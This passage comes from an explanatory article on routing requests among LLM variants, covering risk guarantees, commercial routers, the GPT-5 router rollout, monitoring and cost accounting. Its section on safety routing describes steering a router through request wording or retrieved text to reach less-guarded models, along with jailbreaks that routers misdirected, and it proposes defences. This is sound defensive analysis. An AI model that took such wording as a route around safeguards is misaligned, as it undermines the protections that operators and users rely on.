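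Kotte's guarantee gives 90% confidence that the chosen threshold meets the target. The similar-sounding guarantee in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) holds on average over many possible sets of calibration questions, so a particular deployment can exceed the target without violating the guarantee.

The guarantee may also limit errors as a share of all requests instead of released answers. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give the example of a stage that accepts 10 of 100 answers, two of them wrong. The error rate among accepted answers is 20%, but the stage adds 2 percentage points to the error rate across all requests. A developer can then divide one error limit among the stages and see which stage exceeds its share.

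In the cascade, however, a request that every stage rejects still gets the most confident answer available. The guarantee counts that answer as zero risk even if it is wrong. A cascade that rejected everything would therefore meet any risk limit while sending every user an answer that no stage accepted. The main comparison uses a loose risk limit of 45%, so it does not show that the method works for a service that needs a low error rate.

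All these guarantees assume that future requests resemble the calibration questions. Suppose a threshold releases answers with a 2% error rate on easy requests and 12% on hard ones. If 70% of released answers are to easy requests, the overall error rate is 5%. If that share falls to 40%, the error rate rises to 8%, even though the models and threshold haven't changed. According to *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, the expected error rate exceeds the target by no more than the largest increase, at any threshold, in the share of requests that receive an accepted wrong answer. But a developer needs labelled examples of the new requests to estimate that increase.

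Kotte tested larger changes by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another where the model's overall error rate was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not prevent these failures, but it cut violations from 60% to 4% when the change was gradual. This adjustment requires feedback on whether the released answers were right. A new model, prompt or controller can also change how scores relate to errors, so the developer has to recalibrate the threshold after any such change.

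## Running a controller in production

Once a controller serves real users, the developer no longer has known correct answers to check it against, and costs can change without warning. *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that the cost per run of the company's AI code reviewer had doubled. Cloudflare examined the reviewer's token use, then cached prompts and routed requests between models, which cut the bill by 68%. That figure covers both changes, so it does not show how much routing saved.

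Another company, Manifest, which sells a gateway for model calls, gave up on routing and withdrew its router. In *Everyone is building LLM routers, we deprecated ours*, Perez (2026) explains the decision and argues that a single well-tested model is the best choice for most uses. Tests by Wang and colleagues support that view, since no commercial router in them beat a weighted coin.

### Cloudflare's Auto Router

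Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) announced a router for AI Gateway, the company's service for sending requests to different models. A classifier on Cloudflare's network rates each request, and the router weighs expected answer quality against token cost. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the classifier scores each request's complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on earlier context.

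In Cloudflare's own benchmark, Auto Router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of a failure. If a request costs C with Opus and each failure costs the user F, the router saves money overall when

0.1F < (2/3)C, or F < 6.7C.

If Opus costs 30 cents per request, the router saves 20 cents per request, but failures cancel that saving if they cost more than $2 each. A programmer could easily spend more than $2 worth of time finding and fixing a bad code change.

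The benchmark result also doesn't show whether the classifier is better than random choice. If a cheap model costs 5% as much as Opus, sending a random 30% of requests to Opus and the rest to the cheap model would also cost about a third as much as using Opus for everything. This mix would outscore Auto Router if the cheap model scored fewer than 14 points below Opus.

LiteLLM, which makes a similar gateway, compared two of its own routers with a control that shuffled the choices among three Gemini models while keeping the cost the same. In its *Auto Routing Benchmark*, a semantic router saved about 58%, got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right and did significantly better than the control. A router that scored complexity by fixed rules got 71 right and did not do significantly better than the control. Its complexity score was barely better than chance at predicting when the cheap model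 would do well enough (0.524, where 0.5 is chance). The shuffled control is easier to beat than a mix of the two best-value models, because it keeps any poor-value models in the pool.

Rules of this kind often measure how a request looks. The free classifier from TrueFoundry, another gateway company, checks for long prompts, phrases such as "first, then" and more than three question marks. TrueFoundry acknowledges that the classifier measures a prompt's form, not its difficulty, so it can misjudge a short but hard request.

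A developer can instead train a classifier on examples from their own service. Merge's *Custom classifiers* gives the example of a one-line support message that requires difficult account reconciliation. The developer labels prompts from 0 (trivial) to 1 (complex), and the software splits them into two groups at 0.5. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averages the lists in each group. It then scores a new request's complexity by how much closer its list is to the complex average than to the simple one. But the labels are the developer's judgement, and the cheap model may handle a request well even if it looks complex.

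### Stakes in a long session

InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how Auto Router would keep track of what is at stake during a long agent session. *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say* (Eisele, 2026) gives the example of a Java service that creates duplicate orders after a timeout. Suppose the user explains at the start that the service charges customers, and forty turns later writes "set the retry limit to 5". That last message is short and clear, but a mistake could charge customers twice.

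Some classifiers read too little of the conversation to detect this. The one TrueFoundry describes reads only the latest user message and the latest system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. It ignores earlier turns, the model's replies and tool results. If the user mentioned the payments at the start, the classifier has no record of them unless the system message includes them.

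Showing the classifier more messages is one remedy. LiteLLM tested this on 21 command-line tasks. The last column below shows the total cost divided by the number of tasks solved.

| Classifier | User messages read | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 14 | $12.86 | $0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 16 | $18.58 | $1.16 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 | 16 | $14.34 | $0.90 |
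| None (always Opus 5) | – | 16 | $19.74 | $1.23 |

Having the controller read three messages instead of one raised the cost by 44% and solved two more tasks, a difference that could be chance. A better classifier solved as many tasks as the three-message version while reading only one message. A controller that reads three messages would also still miss anything said forty turns earlier.

The controller can instead store the stakes as part of the session. If sₜ is the stored level after turn t and xₜ is the classifier's score for the new message, a simple rule is

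sₜ = max(sₜ₋₁, xₜ).

The level can then rise but not fall, so a routine message late in the session keeps the protection that the first message needed. But false alarms also last. If the classifier wrongly gives a high score on 2% of turns, and these errors are independent, about 55% of harmless sessions will have a high level by turn 40. The controller needs a way to reset the level, for example when the user starts a new task. Developers can also set the level themselves for tools that spend money or delete data.

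### Work without checkable answers

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI, complained in June 2026 that routers use models that are too weak for tasks without checkable answers. This is an observation rather than a measurement, but it has a plausible explanation. Developers can easily collect training labels for maths or code, because a program can mark the answers. A program can't mark a strategy memo or a difficult letter in the same way, so a router trained on checkable work has little evidence that a stronger model would help with such writing.

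Published tests of routers have a similar gap. TrueFoundry reports that its router kept 98% of the baseline's quality, but the grading was deterministic, so it covered only answers that a program can mark. LiteLLM's benchmark also compared each router's answers with those of the strongest model. The semantic router won 46.8% of these comparisons and the rule-based one won 41.5%, where 50% would mean equal quality. Such comparisons are still a limited test for long documents, because an expert may need an hour to find a flaw in the reasoning.

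Until they have evidence from their own users, developers can route open-ended work by its stakes instead of how difficult it looks. They can also show people pairs of replies, one from a weak variant and one from a strong variant, without naming the models, and ask people which reply in each pair they would use.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 shows what can happen when a controller fails. According to the launch description, quoted by SemiAnalysis, GPT-5 has an efficient model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones and a real-time router. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted the router as a solution to a confusing list of models.

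The next day, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been down for part of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI was also adjusting the router's decision boundary, which determines when a request goes to the stronger model.

Users had noticed the fault from the quality of the answers. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman addresses ‘bumpy’ GPT-5 rollout, bringing 4o back* describes complaints on Reddit that GPT-5 worked worse than the older GPT-4o. According to *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, the router kept choosing weaker variants unless people added phrases such as "think harder". Users also disliked GPT-5's shorter replies, so the complaints do not show how much harm the fault did.

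Counting the controller's choices can reveal such a fault before users complain. Suppose a controller normally sends 20% of requests to the strong variant. If requests are independent, the chance that 50 in a row go to the weak one is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. A busy service would receive 50 requests within seconds, so an automatic alarm could go off almost at once.

The developer also has to decide in advance what happens when the controller fails. If the model-based classifier in TrueFoundry's gateway fails or takes too long, the gateway can still get the user an answer by falling back on the simpler rules or sending every request to a price tier the developer has chosen. Defaulting to a strong model protects quality but could multiply the bill during a long failure, so it needs a spending limit and an alarm.

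OpenAI then gave users more control by adding two manual modes alongside the automatic one in August 2025 and bringing back GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Altman still expected most people to want the automatic mode.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select "Thinking" for more reasoning. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's reason, to "maximize choice", but presents the change as a way to cut costs. The Decoder suggests that people disliked waiting, since reasoning models can take several minutes to answer.

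The change had a downside for people who never open the model menu. The Decoder reports that use of reasoning had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. More people were using the stronger models, but these figures don't measure whether the router sent the right questions to those models.

By mid-2026, OpenAI let people with access to the model menu turn automatic switching on or off. On 14 September 2026, it retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers too, except for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Since then, users have set a thinking level themselves, from "Instant" upwards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT Business still has a setting that lets the system add more thinking automatically.

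ChatGPT still changes models when a user reaches a limit. On the $200 plan, for example, it switches users who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the medium level. A developer investigating a drop in quality should check for these switches as well as classifier mistakes.

### Safety routing and deliberate misrouting

A controller can choose models for safety as well as to save money. The Decoder reports that the GPT-5 router sent conversations with signs of distress to models better suited to them. To do this, a controller has to detect that a conversation is sensitive even when the question is easy.

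Because such conversations are rare, most of those the controller flags may be false alarms. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is sensitive, and the controller catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 sensitive ones and 999 others, so only about 8% of the flagged conversations are sensitive. This error rate may be acceptable if a false alarm means only a slower reply, but it is harder to justify if the other variant refuses more requests. OpenAI notes that its safeguards for biology and cybersecurity can occasionally affect legitimate work.

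If the ordinary variant handles distress badly, the 10 missed conversations get the worst response in the system. Every variant in the pool should therefore meet a minimum standard of safety, with routing as an added protection.

People can also steer a controller on purpose through the wording of a request. ChatGPT users did this harmlessly when they wrote "think harder", but others might do it to run up the developer's bill or to reach a variant with weaker safeguards. In a pipeline, the wording may also come from a web page or document that a tool has retrieved.

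Misrouting can weaken safety even when nobody intends it. In a benchmark cited by Moslem and Kelleher, routers sent some jailbreaking attempts to less safe models.

A developer can run the same safety check on every request and final answer, whichever model wrote the answer. For sensitive stages, the controller can choose a model using facts that users cannot change, such as an account's permissions or the tool that the stage is about to call. A spending limit on each account contains the cost of requests worded to get the strongest model. After a failure, the controller should default to a well-guarded model, since someone might otherwise overload the classifier to reach a less guarded one. Developers should test these defences on the complete system as well as on each model.

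### Logging choices and sampling alternatives

Monitoring starts with a log of every choice the controller makes. For each step, the log should include the type of task, the exact version and effort setting of the chosen model, the cost, and whether anyone accepted the result. It should also include the scores, the threshold and any fallback that led to the choice. A model's written explanation is a poor substitute for these, because it may not describe what determined the choice.

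The log records only what the chosen variant did. To find out what another would have done, the developer can also send a small random sample of requests to a second variant and have someone mark both results without knowing which model wrote them. The sample has to be random because the requests that users complain about are not typical. In a pipeline, the second run should start from the same saved state and continue through all the remaining stages, and its final answer should be marked. An agent's second run needs a copy of the real environment, because otherwise it might repeat an action such as placing an order. If another company provides the second variant, the developer also needs permission to send users' data there.

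Suppose a developer samples 400 requests that the controller gave to a cheap model and runs a strong model on them too.

| Type of request | Sampled | Only strong model right | Only cheap model right | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 200 | 6 | 4 | 1 ± 3 points |
| Reconciling accounts | 100 | 30 | 8 | 22 ± 11 points |
| Other office work | 100 | 12 | 8 | 4 ± 9 points |
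| All | 400 | 48 | 20 | 7 ± 4 points |

The strong model succeeded on 12% of the requests after the cheap one had failed, but this overstates the number of routing errors, because the cheap model also won 5% of the time. Some of these wins on each side are luck. The difference of 7 points is a better estimate of what escalating all these requests would gain. If u and v are the shares that only the strong model and only the cheap model got right, the margin of error for n requests, at 95% confidence, is about

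1.96 × √((u + v − (u − v)²) / n).

If the strong model costs 8 cents more per request, each extra right answer costs about 36 cents on account reconciliation and $8 on short factual questions. The developer should also run the cheap model on a sample of the requests that went to the strong one. If the strong model is only 3 percentage points more accurate on that sample, using it for more account reconciliation instead would raise accuracy at the same cost.

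### Changes in the work and the pool

The results of a sample go out of date as the work changes. In the example, reconciling accounts makes up a quarter of the requests. If it grew to half, with the rest split equally between the other two types, the gain from escalating would rise from 7 points to about 12.

The developer can detect such a shift by tracking the share of each type of task. Cloudflare's *Identify AI model overuse with User Insights* (2026) describes a free tool that breaks down usage by task, model, turn and user. This breakdown shows where people use an expensive model, but the developer has to compare the models' results to find out whether people needed it.

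A new model in the pool needs testing, and so does a new version of an existing one. The model in use can change without any action by the user. In ChatGPT, for example, the GPT-6 rollout moved people who had selected "Latest" to GPT-6, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on it. Developers can avoid unexpected changes by specifying exact versions where the provider allows it. Before a planned change, they can replay saved requests with the new model, then send it a small random share of live traffic and compare its results with the old model's. The replay has to include the other stages, because a better drafter may work badly with the existing reviser.

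Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* (2026) encourages developers to evaluate the router's cost and quality on their own workload. The test should compare the router with the best single model and a random mix of models as well as the most expensive model, since almost any router costs less than the most expensive one.

### Counting the cost of accepted results

Eisele wants to compare what it costs to reach a change that the user can accept, because repeated explanations and corrections can use up the savings from a cheaper model. The measure is

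cost per accepted result = (model calls + controller + checks + people's time) / number of accepted results.

A model that costs less per request can cost more overall if people have to correct more of its results. Suppose a cheap model costs 10 cents per request and people have to correct 40 of every 100 results, at $5 each. Each accepted result then costs $2.10 on average. If a strong model costs 50 cents per request and needs 25 corrections per 100 results, each accepted result costs $1.75.

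The developer should also report the share of requests that end in an accepted result, because a controller can lower its cost per result by stopping work on hard requests. In LiteLLM's test, the GPT-4o mini classifier cost less per solved task when it read one message instead of three, but it solved two fewer tasks. The sampled checks have to continue because a user may accept an answer with a fault that appears only later.

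### Letting users override the choice

Eisele would be comfortable leaving routine choices to a controller, but wants to see which model it picked and to step in when an investigation gets stuck. To allow this, the controller must show the model's name and let the user change the model for one request or for the rest of the task. Microsoft's router also lets developers steer individual requests. Users who can override choices made for quality need not be able to override those made for safety. OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers but continued to switch models for safety.

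If users often switch to a stronger model for one type of task, the controller is probably choosing too weak a model for it. The developer should confirm this with the random sample before changing a threshold, because some users always pick the strongest model, others never find the menu, and nobody switches models over an error they haven't noticed.
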